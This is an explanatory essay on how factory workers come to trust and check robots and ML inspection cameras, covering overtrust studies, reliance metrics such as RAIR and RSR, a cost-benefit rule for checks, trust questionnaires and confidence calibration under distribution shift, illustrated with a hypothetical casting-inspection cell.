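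| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust, out of 10 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average checks per week | not applicable | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

58% of the imaginary cats died. Each cat could survive two and a half days without food, so checking every other day, or three to four times a week, would have saved it. The average participant started close to that rate but drifted away from it.

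Participants had less evidence of reliability than their rising trust might suggest. They saw a feeding result only on the days they checked, about eight in the first three weeks. Eight successes in a row are compatible with a robot that fails on up to 31% of days. The quiet days on safari seem to have built trust as well, although participants learned nothing about the robot on those days. When people count such days as successes, silent errors inflate their tally. The problem also reinforces itself, because people who check less have fewer chances to discover that they should check more.

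Seeing the robot fail beforehand made little lasting difference. Participants who had watched a video of it failing started with an average trust of 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who had watched it succeed. After one faultless week, the averages were 6.8 and 7.6. The type of video had no significant effect on the number of checks or on how many cats died. If the same holds in a factory, showing operators the camera's mistakes during training could lose most of its effect within days.

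The drive was deliberately boring, and no real cat was in danger. Some participants may have stopped checking because they were tired of the video rather than because they trusted the robot.

Monitoring can also get worse while people appear to work just as hard. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The rest received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The researchers staged Panda's inspection so that it caught every defect in the first three blocks of 80 images and missed five in the last block. The task took about 90 minutes, and nobody received feedback on their performance.

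People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and those double-checking the robot found 3.3. Participants had to move a small window over the board with the mouse to see any part of it clearly, so the researchers could measure how much of it they examined. Both groups examined around 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people double-checking the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw, which a supervisor would not have noticed by watching or timing them.

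Part of the explanation may be that searchers become less alert when there is almost nothing to find, whether or not they share the job with a robot. Panda had marked every defect in the first three blocks, so its partners searched 240 images without finding anything new, while people working alone had 72 defects to find in the same images. The experiment can't separate this effect from reliance on Panda. In the casting cell the two would occur together, since so few passed castings are defective.

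Double-checking was still worthwhile. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects, and its partners found about two-thirds of the other five. Assuming the partners left Panda's correct marks in place, each pair caught about 98% of the defects, compared with 80% for people working alone. If the partners had been as alert as people working alone, they would have missed fewer than one of those five defects on average, instead of 1.7.

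A better first inspector may make the second one less careful. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier research on pairs of people found no drop in effort when the first inspector was moderately reliable, and a poor one could even make the second try harder. The casting camera's false alarms might similarly keep the worker careful with flagged parts, but they give the worker no particular reason to doubt the passed parts, where the dangerous errors are.

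### Does feeling safe make a robot seem right?

Trusting the arm to move safely could lead workers to trust the camera more too. To test this, researchers would need two robots that make equally accurate decisions but move differently around people, for instance one that slows down gradually and one that stops abruptly at the same safe distance. If trust does carry over from movement to decisions, workers should accept more of the smoother robot's decisions. Published tests of this kind are hard to find.

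*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest substitute, and it varied how attentive a robot seemed. Eighty students took turns with a robotic dog, controlled by a hidden researcher, to search outdoors for cubes with symbols that the students needed to decipher a code. The dog reliably found useful cubes for some students but found only one for others. It also behaved either attentively or indifferently. The attentive dog followed the student around, danced when the student found a useful cube and lowered its head when the cube was useless. The indifferent dog kept its distance and did not react.

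Each student then solved nine visual puzzles. The dog indicated an answer to each puzzle before the student chose, and five of its answers were wrong. The students did not learn which answers were right, so in this phase they had no feedback on their own performance or the robot's.

Students whose attentive dog had searched badly copied about as many of its wrong answers as students whose dog had searched well. Students copied fewer from the indifferent dog after it had searched just as badly. The difference between the two poor searchers was of borderline statistical significance for copied answers, but much clearer in the trust questionnaire. In interviews, 68% of students with the attentive but poor searcher expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those with the indifferent one. Among students whose dog had searched well, 72% expressed high trust if it was attentive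 and 68% if it was indifferent.

The students had noticed the poor searching. They rated the poor searchers' competence at 5.5 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.0 for the good ones. Some students excused the attentive dog's mistakes because they made similar ones themselves. One trusted it because it "made me feel that I could count on it".

Physical safety can look like attentiveness in a robot cell, though the two are different. An arm that slows as a person approaches and waits for them to finish appears to be paying attention. An earlier experiment that Manor and colleagues describe is even closer to the situation of a worker without feedback, because people had no information about the robot's competence. The robot looked like a desk lamp. When it leaned and turned towards people as they talked about their plans, they trusted its abilities more and said its attentiveness implied competence.

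In the glass factory, by contrast, operators soon stopped worrying about collisions but remained cautious about the quality of the swabbing. This suggests that feeling safe did not strongly affect their opinion of the robot's work. But these operators could inspect bottles and expected blame for defects, so they had both the means and the motive to judge the work separately. Together, the two studies suggest that feeling safe is most likely to affect trust in a robot's decisions when workers have no other way to judge them, which is the case for hidden pores but not for dropped castings.

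People often trust machines' decisions anyway, so high decision trust in a safe robot doesn't prove spillover. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home-care robot contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to believe the robot and usually assumed that the person had forgotten or overlooked something, whether the robot communicated with high or low transparency. People in the advice experiments also trusted AI assistants from the start, even though physical safety is irrelevant to a chatbot.

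Manor and colleagues suggest that a warehouse robot could lean, gaze and gesture cheerfully at workers to preserve their trust despite occasional errors. That would help if workers had lost more trust than the errors warranted. Otherwise, it would keep trust high when the errors should lower it.

In an emergency, physical safety depends directly on the robot's decision. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports the best-known demonstration of overtrust in robots, a 2016 experiment with artificial smoke and fire alarms. All 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes, according to Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked.

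Later studies of robot-guided evacuation had mixed results. In the simulations in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023), most people followed a crowd instead of the robot. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), more people followed the robot when it explained its directions. In a physical experiment with 112 people, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), about 95% followed a robot to a distant and less familiar exit. That figure doesn't show whether people would follow a robot they knew was faulty. Evacuees also have little time to think, whereas a worker in the casting cell makes the same low-key choice a thousand times a shift.

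### How little is known about experienced workers

Almost none of this evidence comes from people who have worked with a robot for months. In the studies that Hopko and colleagues reviewed, participants were 27 years old on average, and only 18 of the 61 papers described any training. In *Integrating collaborative robots in manufacturing, logistics, and agriculture*, Pietrantoni, Favilla and colleagues (2024) found moderate to high trust in cobots among 31 technical experts, but they did not survey the operators who would work beside the machines.

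About a quarter of Legler and Bullinger's participants had worked in production, and more than two-thirds were probably students. The researchers report that production experience made no difference to trust after practice. But they treat a Bayes factor below 1 as favouring no difference, and the factor for this comparison was 2.06, which is weak evidence of a difference. They do not say which group trusted the robot more.

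Months of work could push trust in either direction. The line specialist in the glass factory learned from his bottle figures that the robot was useful, while Ullrich and colleagues' participants checked less with every uneventful week. The outcome in a real cell may depend on whether the operator ever sees the results.

Short experiments also have to make errors far more common than they are in production. Legler and Bullinger's gesture control failed in two cycles out of five during the failure scenarios, and Panda missed five defects in its last 80 images. A worker in the casting cell would handle about 190 castings in 90 minutes, most likely with no missed defects. To observe how workers respond to errors that rare, researchers would have to follow them for many shifts and establish the ground truth for castings that the plant never checks.

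## How much reliance is warranted and how it can be measured

A worker who checks fewer castings each week may be right to do so. Checks take time, and if the camera's model is nearly always right, most checks find no errors. Whether the worker checks too little depends on the cost of a check (c), the probability that a check catches an error if there is one (q), the probability that the model's decision is right (p), and the loss if a wrong decision goes through (L).

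### When a check is worth its cost

A worker who accepts a decision unchecked faces an expected loss of (1 − p)L. A worker who checks pays c, and still loses L whenever the model is wrong and the check fails to reveal it. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

c + (1 − q)(1 − p)L < (1 − p)L,

which simplifies to

c < q(1 − p)L.

The right-hand side is the average loss that one check prevents.

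In the casting cell, 2 of the 933 passed castings are defective, so 1 − p is 0.21%. Suppose a check costs €2 of the worker's time and catches 80% of defects. If a defective casting costs the plant €200 in rework, a check prevents an average loss of €0.34, which is less than the check costs. If the casting goes into a brake and a defect costs €50,000, a check prevents an average loss of about €86 and is worthwhile. A check breaks even when a defect costs about €1,170. Two factories with equally accurate cameras could therefore both be right if one checked no passed castings and the other checked them all.

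People seem to weigh stakes against effort in roughly this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a correct answer is worth much more than the effort of finding it. They are more careful with an email to their boss than with judging the mood of a tweet. A worker in the casting cell can feel how much effort a check takes and may know what a defect costs, but without feedback the worker cannot see p, and often cannot see q either.

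The rule assumes that a check never turns a right decision into a wrong one. This is a reasonable simplification for passed castings, where the worst result is that the worker scraps a sound part, but it can be badly wrong for flagged castings. If a sound casting is worth €30 and the worker recognises all 49 that were falsely flagged, rechecking the flagged castings saves €1,470 a shift. But a worker who overlooks 20% of defects would also clear 3 or 4 of the 18 defective castings that the camera had caught. At €200 per defect, these mistakes cost about €720 a shift, and rechecking still saves money after €134 for the worker's time. At €50,000 per defect, they cost about €180,000, so the plant should scrap every flagged casting without rechecking it, even though 73% of them are sound.

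### What sets the right level in safety-critical work

L depends on how severe an error is and how easily someone can undo it. A porous casting needs some rework if a leak test catches it before delivery, but it may kill someone if the pore is discovered on the road. A reliable test later in production therefore justifies more reliance on the camera, but only for the kinds of defect that the test can find.

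A check is useless if the worker can't act on it in time. Inspecting a casting takes seconds, and the casting stays where it is. A moving arm leaves much less time, as a formula in Borboni, Pagani and colleagues (2023), *Role of Reference Frames for a Safe Human–Robot Interaction*, illustrates. It gives the minimum distance between a person and a robot that has to stop before they meet:

distance = v_h(T + v_r/a) + v_r T + v_r²/(2a) + C.

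Here v_h and v_r are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other, T is the reaction time, a is the robot's deceleration, and C allows for uncertainty about their positions. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the default in the technical specification for collaborative robots, and the arm moves at 1 metre per second, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the distance needed. A worker who took a full second to notice a wrong movement and press a button would need 2.6 metres for the reaction alone. At the distances at which people share work with a cobot, q is nearly zero for this kind of error, so protection has to come from automatic stops instead of the worker's vigilance.

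The operator's skill also affects q, but overall skill can be misleading because the relevant measure is how often the operator catches the errors the model actually makes. If a defect costs €2,000 and the worker spots 80% of the defects that the camera misses, a check prevents an average loss of €3.43, which justifies spending €2 on it. If the worker still spots 80% of all defects but only 20% of those the camera misses, because both have trouble with the same faint pores, the check prevents an average loss of only €0.86. A second inspector with different weaknesses, or a different kind of test, could be more useful than a better inspector who overlooks the same flaws as the camera.

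### When nobody knows how often the model is right

For a single decision, a worker who is uncertain about p can apply the rule to the average of the plausible error rates, weighted by their probabilities. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify more checks, but this average can be much higher than the most likely rate. Suppose a defect costs €1,000. There is a 90% chance that the camera works normally and a 10% chance that its detection rate has dropped to 50%, in which case 1.06% of passed castings are defective. At the normal error rate, a check prevents an average loss of €1.71 and is not worthwhile. The weighted average error rate is 0.30%, which raises the average loss prevented to €2.39 and makes the check worthwhile.

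The worker needs only enough evidence to tell whether the error rate, p, is above or below the break-even point, c/(qL). How much evidence that takes depends on the stakes. The last column below shows how many passed castings someone would have to test without finding a defect to be 95% confident that skipping checks is justified. These numbers assume a test, such as an X-ray, that reveals every defect.

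| Loss from one defective casting | Break-even error rate among passed castings | Defect-free tests needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €200 | 1.25% | about 240 |
| €2,000 | 0.125% | about 2,400 |
| €50,000 | 0.005% | about 60,000 |

At 20 tests a shift, collecting the evidence would take 12 shifts for garden furniture. For brakes it would take 3,000 shifts, or about 15 years, and the camera would have to stay the same throughout. Direct testing can therefore rarely justify skipping checks where errors are most serious. The plant has to keep checking or estimate p another way, such as from the model's confidence or from planted defects.

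The rule also undervalues checks on a new camera. It counts only the loss that a check prevents on the casting being checked, but each result is also evidence about p that can improve thousands of later decisions. If the plant misjudges p, the error affects every casting, so the losses don't average out over a shift as ordinary bad luck does.

### Injuries and checking costs

Many people would reject this calculation when L includes an injury. The factory saves the €2 while the worker or a driver bears the harm, and an expected cost doesn't distinguish between them. The rule would also allow more injuries when wages rise, because a higher c makes checks less worthwhile, even though an injured hand is just as serious where labour is expensive.

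These are good reasons not to let the rule decide how well a machine must protect people. But a worker's attention is limited whether or not costs are weighed, and a worker who has to check every casting at the pace of the line may check none of them properly. It is more defensible to set the highest tolerable risk of injury first, whatever it costs to meet, and then apply the rule only to choices within that limit. The rule can also rank checks without putting a price on anyone, by giving priority to those that prevent the most harm per minute of the worker's time.

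### Measures of reliance

Once the right level of reliance is known, researchers still need to measure how far people depart from it. The two simplest measures record only what people do:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the model's / all answers

switch fraction = answers changed to match the model's / initial disagreements.

In 2023, Schemmer and others introduced two measures that also account for whether the person or the model was right. As Raees and Papangelis define them, relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the model's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the model was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person kept their first answer, among those where that answer was right and the model was wrong.

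A hypothetical test shows how the measures differ. Three workers judge the same 200 castings, giving a first answer for each, then seeing the camera's answer and giving a final one. X-rays determine the correct answers. For simplicity, all three workers give the same first answers. They and the camera are both right on 140 castings and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 50, and the camera is right on 30 of these. The camera is therefore 85% correct, and each worker's first answers are 80% correct.

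The disagreements have a pattern a worker could learn. On 30 castings with a dull surface, the camera is right 26 times. On 20 shiny ones, where glare interferes with it, it is right only 4 times. One worker always adopts the camera's answer. Another adopts it on a haphazard selection of 30 castings, 20 where it is right and 10 where it is wrong. A third adopts it only on the dull castings, which is the best anyone can do with this information.

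| | Always follows | Follows haphazardly | Follows on dull castings | Needs ground truth? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement fraction | 100% | 90% | 90% | No |
| Switch fraction | 100% | 60% | 60% | No |
| RAIR | 100% | 67% | 87% | Yes |
| RSR | 0% | 50% | 80% | Yes |
| Final accuracy | 85% | 85% | 91% | Yes |
| Reliance loss | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Discrimination loss | 0% | 100% | 0% | Yes |

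RAIR and RSR can distinguish the haphazard worker from the one who follows the camera on dull castings. The agreement and switch fractions can't, although the second worker gets 12 more castings right. Final accuracy alone can't distinguish the haphazard worker from the one who always follows the camera, because both score 85%, no better than the camera by itself, but for opposite reasons.

The last two rows separate those reasons. They come from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, who compare people with an ideal decision-maker that sees the same information and always picks the answer with the better expected result. Let R be the ideal decision-maker's score, R₀ the score from always following either the model or the person, whichever is better, and B the score that the person actually achieved. Let R_m be the best score possible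 for someone who follows the model exactly as often as this person does. Then

reliance loss = (R − R_m) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (R_m − B) / (R − R₀).

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. In the casting test, R is 182 castings and R₀ is 170. Someone who adopts the camera's answer every time cannot score above 170, so the worker who always follows it loses all 12 castings through over-reliance. The haphazard worker follows the camera as often as the ideal decision-maker but loses 12 castings by following it on the wrong ones. A warning to trust the camera less might help the first worker, but the haphazard worker needs to know about glare to judge when to follow it.

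The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment in which Bansal and others had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. They suspected that explanations made participants over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. The size of that loss is uncertain because an ideal score is hard to estimate when every question is different. Treating the collected data as the whole truth overstates what an ideal decision-maker could know. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

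In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so consistently better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from human judgement. Similarly, a worker can be sensible and still add nothing if the camera is better on every kind of casting.

Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance by hindsight. Researchers commonly define appropriate reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. By that standard, a worker who fits passed castings, each with a 1 in 466 chance of a defect, relies appropriately about 465 times for every inappropriate one, despite having the same information each time. Judging the decision by its expected result is fairer, and it accounts for unequal losses, as when a missed defect costs €50,000 and a false alarm €30.

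RAIR and RSR also have the hindsight problem, but they remain useful as a pair. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Reporting only one measure would have hidden either the gain or the loss. A single combined score can also mislead, because it can rise simply when people follow the AI more and the AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, without evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

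Another common scheme, used in 10 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, counts any acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance. In the casting test, it would count all three workers as over-relying on the camera for the 10 castings that they would have misjudged even without it.

A working production line rarely provides the data for any of these measures except the agreement fraction. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave an answer before they saw the AI's. A worker on the line sees the camera's result first, so nobody records an independent judgement to compare it with. The plant can still measure agreement by counting how many passed castings the worker fits without checking.

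A plant that collected workers' first answers and X-rayed everything would still have to analyse passes and flags separately. Suppose a worker judging alone would recognise all 49 of a shift's false alarms and 80% of its 2 missed defects. If this worker rejected every false alarm but accepted every wrong pass, RSR would be 97% overall but zero for the passes, where the expensive errors are.

### What trust questionnaires measure

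Researchers have often measured trust instead of reliance, because a questionnaire is easy to hand out and requires no ground truth. Scores on a good questionnaire do vary with performance. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, which validated an established scale, found that people rated high-performing versions of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant and a medical app 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher than low-performing ones, a very large difference. But a score can reflect only the performance that people know about, so it doesn't change when the system makes errors they don't notice.

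A questionnaire designed for industrial robots has ten statements for people to rate. Four concern safe co-operation, four the reliability of the robot and its gripper, and two the robot's motion and pick-up speed. Borboni and colleagues used it with 40 people, only four of whom had worked with robots before, who fastened screws into parts that a cobot had brought them. Most were comfortable, but almost half said that the gripper did not seem reliable, even though their answers to another statement suggested that they trusted it. When asked why, participants said they had initially worried that the gripper might crush their fingers.

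A statement about reliability had therefore measured fear of injury. None of the three groups of statements covers whether an inspection model's verdicts are right, so a worker who feels safe beside the arm but has no opinion of the inspection camera could still have a high total score. A factory could add statements about each ML decision, but the answers would still only measure workers' opinions.

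Trust scores are also a limited guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, but differences in the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour.

No questionnaire can establish calibration without a separate measure of the system's performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* had no such measure, so it asked people whether they thought their trust was well matched to the system, and acknowledges that this is different from measuring calibration. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that researchers often assess calibration from overall trust ratings that are not linked to performance.

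Another obstacle is that trust and machine performance are measured in different units, so researchers cannot subtract a camera's 90% detection rate from a trust score of 5 out of 7. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so that researchers can compare them directly. In the casting cell, a supervisor could ask how many of the next 1,000 passed castings the worker expects to be defective. The supervisor could then compare an answer of 20 with the true figure of about 2, if the plant knew it.

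### Trust from sweat and movement

Questionnaires interrupt the work, so some researchers try to estimate trust from bodily signals. Campagna, Chrysostomou and Rehm (2024), in *Investigating Electrodermal Activity for Trust Assessment in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. A robot arm handed each of 20 people a beaker of water presented as hazardous chemicals. The robot performed well in two trials and poorly in two. The best of four models, trained on data from 14 people and tested on the other 6, distinguished high from low trust with 69% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

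The researchers labelled every good trial "high trust" and every poor one "low trust" rather than using participants' own ratings of trust. They did this because people in an earlier study had reported less trust when the robot performed badly or came too close. The model therefore learned to tell from people's sweat how the robot had behaved. Sweating is a sign of arousal, so someone holding out a hand for dangerous chemicals has reasons to sweat that are unrelated to the quality of an inspection model, and an error the operator could not notice would not affect the signal.

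Estimates from movement have reached higher accuracy on a narrower question. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025), 14 people repeatedly held a beaker while a robot poured into it. After each cycle, they said whether the robot's latest movement or their previous favourite did more to promote trust. A model predicted their choice with 84% accuracy from measures such as reaction time, attention to the task and how closely the hand's speed matched the robot's.

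The experiment produced only 210 comparisons, so the researchers added several hundred synthetic ones, labelled by their resemblance to real ones. They appear to have done so before setting aside the test data. If so, the test included synthetic examples, and the 84% figure is probably too optimistic. The same behaviour also meant different things in different people. Paying more attention to the task went with a preference for the new movement in one participant and against it in another.

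The researchers say that such preferences do not directly measure absolute trust. They hope that robots will eventually use the estimates to adapt their movements and foster trust, but trust gained this way would not make an inspection camera more accurate.

### Does calibrated trust improve the work?

Even if researchers could measure trust calibration perfectly, they would still have reason to ask how much it matters. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015), participants worked with an automated aid whose reliability changed in steps between 80% and 95%. How well their trust was calibrated was only weakly associated with their task performance and their detection of the aid's failures.

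Under the checking rule, a more accurate belief improves a decision only if it moves the person across the break-even point. In the casting cell with a €200 loss, a worker should skip the check whenever the camera's passes are more than 98.75% reliable. If the true figure is 99.8%, a worker who believes it is 99% and one who knows the true figure will both skip the check, so the better-calibrated worker gains nothing. Merritt and colleagues' aid may also have stayed above its break-even point. If it was better than unaided judgement even at 80% reliability, people did best to follow it throughout, whatever they thought its exact reliability was. Calibration could matter much more for a model whose performance falls below the break-even point.

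An operator can also know a system's average accuracy without knowing when to doubt it. The haphazard worker in the casting test could have stated the camera's accuracy exactly and still followed it on the shiny castings. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the law-school questions is consistent with this: people lost far more by misjudging when to rely than by relying too much overall.

People may also combine advice with their own judgement inefficiently, even when they understand the adviser well. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, participants judged whether there were more blue or orange dots, with help from an aid that was 93% reliable. Their performance fell well short of the ideal and was closest to the two least efficient of seven statistical models of how two judges might pool their opinions. Whether the aid gave a plain answer or a graded one made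 little difference.

These replies explain the weak association without fully dismissing it. If the association is also weak in factories, a programme could make workers' opinion of the camera more accurate without changing the number of defective products. A plant would learn more by testing whether, after the programme, workers inspect the castings the camera is most likely to misjudge, and whether they find the defects.

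## Model confidence, explanations and self-assessment as substitutes

To inspect the castings that the camera is most likely to misjudge, a worker needs some way to pick them out. Confidence scores could help. Most classifiers immediately produce one with every decision, using almost no extra computation, to estimate the probability that the decision is correct. But nobody can tell whether the scores are accurate without ground truth, so they can substitute for performance feedback only while conditions stay as they were when engineers last checked them.

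### How a confidence score is made and checked

The last layer of a classifier gives each possible answer a raw score. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

probability of answer i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …),

where z_i is the raw score of answer i. If the casting camera gives "sound" a raw score of 2 and "defective" a raw score of −1, the probabilities are 95% and 5%. The camera passes the casting with a confidence of 95%.

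Nothing in this calculation ensures that such passes are right 95% of the time. A model is calibrated if its decisions are right as often as their confidence implies. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), engineers sort decisions into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

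ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of decisions in group b and N is the total.

Suppose engineers test the casting camera on 500 sound and 500 defective castings. It makes 475 flags, of which 450 are right (94.7%), and 525 passes, of which 475 are right (90.5%). For simplicity, suppose it gives every flag a confidence of 94.7% and every pass a confidence of 90.5%. The ECE is then zero. On the production line, where only 2% of castings are defective, the same camera does this:

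| | Decisions per shift | Confidence | Actually right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | 933 | 90.5% | 99.8% | 9.3 points |
| Flags | 67 | 94.7% | 26.9% | 67.9 points |

The ECE is now 0.933 × 9.3 + 0.067 × 67.9, or about 13 points, although the camera works as it did in the test. The error would mislead a worker who used the scores to decide what to check. If a defect costs €1,000, a €2 check that catches 80% of defects costs more than it saves on passed castings, but a worker who believed the 90.5% score would check every one.

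A low ECE does not guarantee a useful score either. A camera that passed every casting with 98% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on this line, but its scores would not help the worker decide which castings to check.

### Why calibration fails after a shift

*Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (2022) lists three traditional types of distribution shift, and each makes confidence scores inaccurate in a different way. The example above is prior probability shift, in which the proportion of each class changes. Engineers can correct for it if they know the new proportions. In the test, the odds that a flag was right were 18 to 1. On the line there are 49 sound castings for every defective one, so the odds become 18 to 49, or 27%, which matches the camera's real performance. But the plant cannot work out the true share of defects from flags alone.

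In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule for what counts as a defect stays the same, as when dirt on the lens blurs the photographs. Softmax still divides 100% among the answers the model was built to give. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, call this a closed-world assumption, because a conventional classifier assigns everything it encounters to a class from its training data, often with high confidence. If a casting arrives with a lump of mould sand stuck to it and nothing similar appeared in the training photographs, the model could pass it with 99% confidence.

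Concept shift changes the correct answer for the same input. If a customer halves the maximum permitted pore size, the photographs and the scores stay the same, but some of the passes become missed defects.

The scores are therefore least dependable when something has changed, which is also when the worker's past experience of the camera is least useful.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Engineers can also use confidence scores to estimate a model's overall accuracy on new, unlabelled data. The simplest method is to average the scores, which gives the model's accuracy if they are still calibrated. Suppose engineers have corrected the casting camera's scores for the share of defects, so that average confidence and accuracy are both 94.9%. Then the lens gets dirty and the detection rate falls from 90% to 50%, raising the number of missed defects from 2 a shift to 10. Each newly missed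 defect gets the same high score as any other pass. Accuracy falls to 94.1%, but average confidence rises to 95.5% because the camera flags fewer castings, and its flags have low confidence scores.

Another method learns a threshold from labelled data. If the model is right on 950 of 1,000 labelled images, engineers find the score that exactly 950 of the images exceed, say 0.80. The share of new images scoring above 0.80 is then the estimated accuracy. This works even if the scores are not true probabilities, as long as images fall below the threshold about as often as the model is wrong. That condition may hold when blur makes the model both less accurate and less confident, but it may fail when a defect is unfamiliar. If 30 of the next 1,000 castings have a new kind of seam and the model passes them all at 0.99, the estimate rises to 95.2% while the real accuracy drops to 92.2%.

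Shift detectors compare recent images, or the features that the model extracts from them, with the training data and raise an alarm when the difference is too large to be chance. They do not estimate accuracy. They assume that harmful changes show up in the images and that harmless ones mostly don't. A brighter lamp could set off the alarm without causing extra errors, while the customer's stricter pore limit would not set it off.

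No refinement can remove the need for an assumption of this kind. Two batches of castings could look identical in photographs even though one has twice as many pores under the surface. Any method that uses only the photographs will estimate the same accuracy for both batches, so it must be wrong about at least one. The assumption has to come from knowledge of the process, such as a foundry engineer's view of which faults are likely after a change of alloy.

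People seem able to use this kind of warning. Park and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, converted a measure of how unfamiliar an input was into a confidence score for users of health applications. The score helped participants act on results with high scores and disregard those with low ones. This is more selective than trusting every result more or less, but it improves decisions only if the unfamiliar cases are the ones the model gets wrong. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, also studied human reliance on models under covariate shift.

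### What people do with a confidence score

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested confidence scores alongside claims about accuracy, using the same speed-dating task as Lu and Yin. Each of 1,224 online workers made 40 predictions with a model's help. They saw the model's confidence in each prediction and were told that it had been right on either 60% or 90% of earlier cases. The confidence scores were always between 50% and 80% for some workers and between 80% and 100% for others. The model was right on either 55% or 95% of the first 20 predictions, but nobody got feedback.

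Even when the model was right only 55% of the time, high confidence scores raised people's estimates of its accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average. High scores did not reliably make people follow the model more, and they had no detectable effect on reported trust. But when people were told that the 55% model was 90% accurate instead of 60%, they switched to its answers about 5.5 percentage points more often and reported more trust, although its predictions and confidence scores were the same in both cases.

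Trust was higher in both cases even though the model had not improved. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that the accuracy claim may have had more influence because people took it as a fact and the confidence score as an estimate. Caution about the scores was partly justified, because only one of the four models in the experiment had scores that were clearly related to whether its predictions were right.

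After the first 20 predictions, people learned how many the model had got right. That figure was then the main influence on how much they relied on the model, and confidence scores had no detectable effect. For the next 20 cases, all the models made the same predictions and were right 80% of the time, compared with 63% for people on their own. People who had seen a model score 55% in the first phase switched to its answers less often than those who had seen 95%, by 0.75 standard deviations, so the low figure discouraged them from taking good advice. Real performance feedback had made their trust less accurate because it came from a small sample of cases that did not resemble the next ones.

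Each person in this experiment saw scores from one fairly narrow range, so the results offer little evidence on whether people can use scores to separate good decisions from bad ones. The experiment by Harris and colleagues comes closer to testing this. Their 130 online participants checked a model that labelled photographs as cats or dogs. Each round showed 15 photographs for 18 seconds. The ten that the model labelled correctly had a green border for high confidence, and the five it got wrong had a yellow border for low confidence. For one group of participants, the five errors were cats and dogs that the model had confused, while for the other they were squirrels and other small mammals, which it had never been trained to recognise.

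| | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on other animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How clear the model's workings seemed, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.18 |
| Time taken to correct an error | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| Errors corrected per round, out of 5 | 4.57 | 4.25 |

When the model was unsure about unfamiliar animals, people found it easier to understand, worked slightly faster and corrected slightly fewer errors. Ratings of the model's performance and willingness to rely on it did not differ significantly. Harris and colleagues suggest that participants may have become complacent, but say the small difference in corrections could also be due to chance. Either way, understanding better why the model was unsure did not improve people's work.

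In this experiment, every photograph with a yellow border was wrong and every one with a green border was right. Some participants still checked the green ones too, which was reasonable because 50 correct green photographs over five rounds are compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. In the casting cell, the most expensive errors would have green borders, because the camera passes a casting with a hidden pore with the same confidence as a sound one.

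### Training a model to predict its own errors

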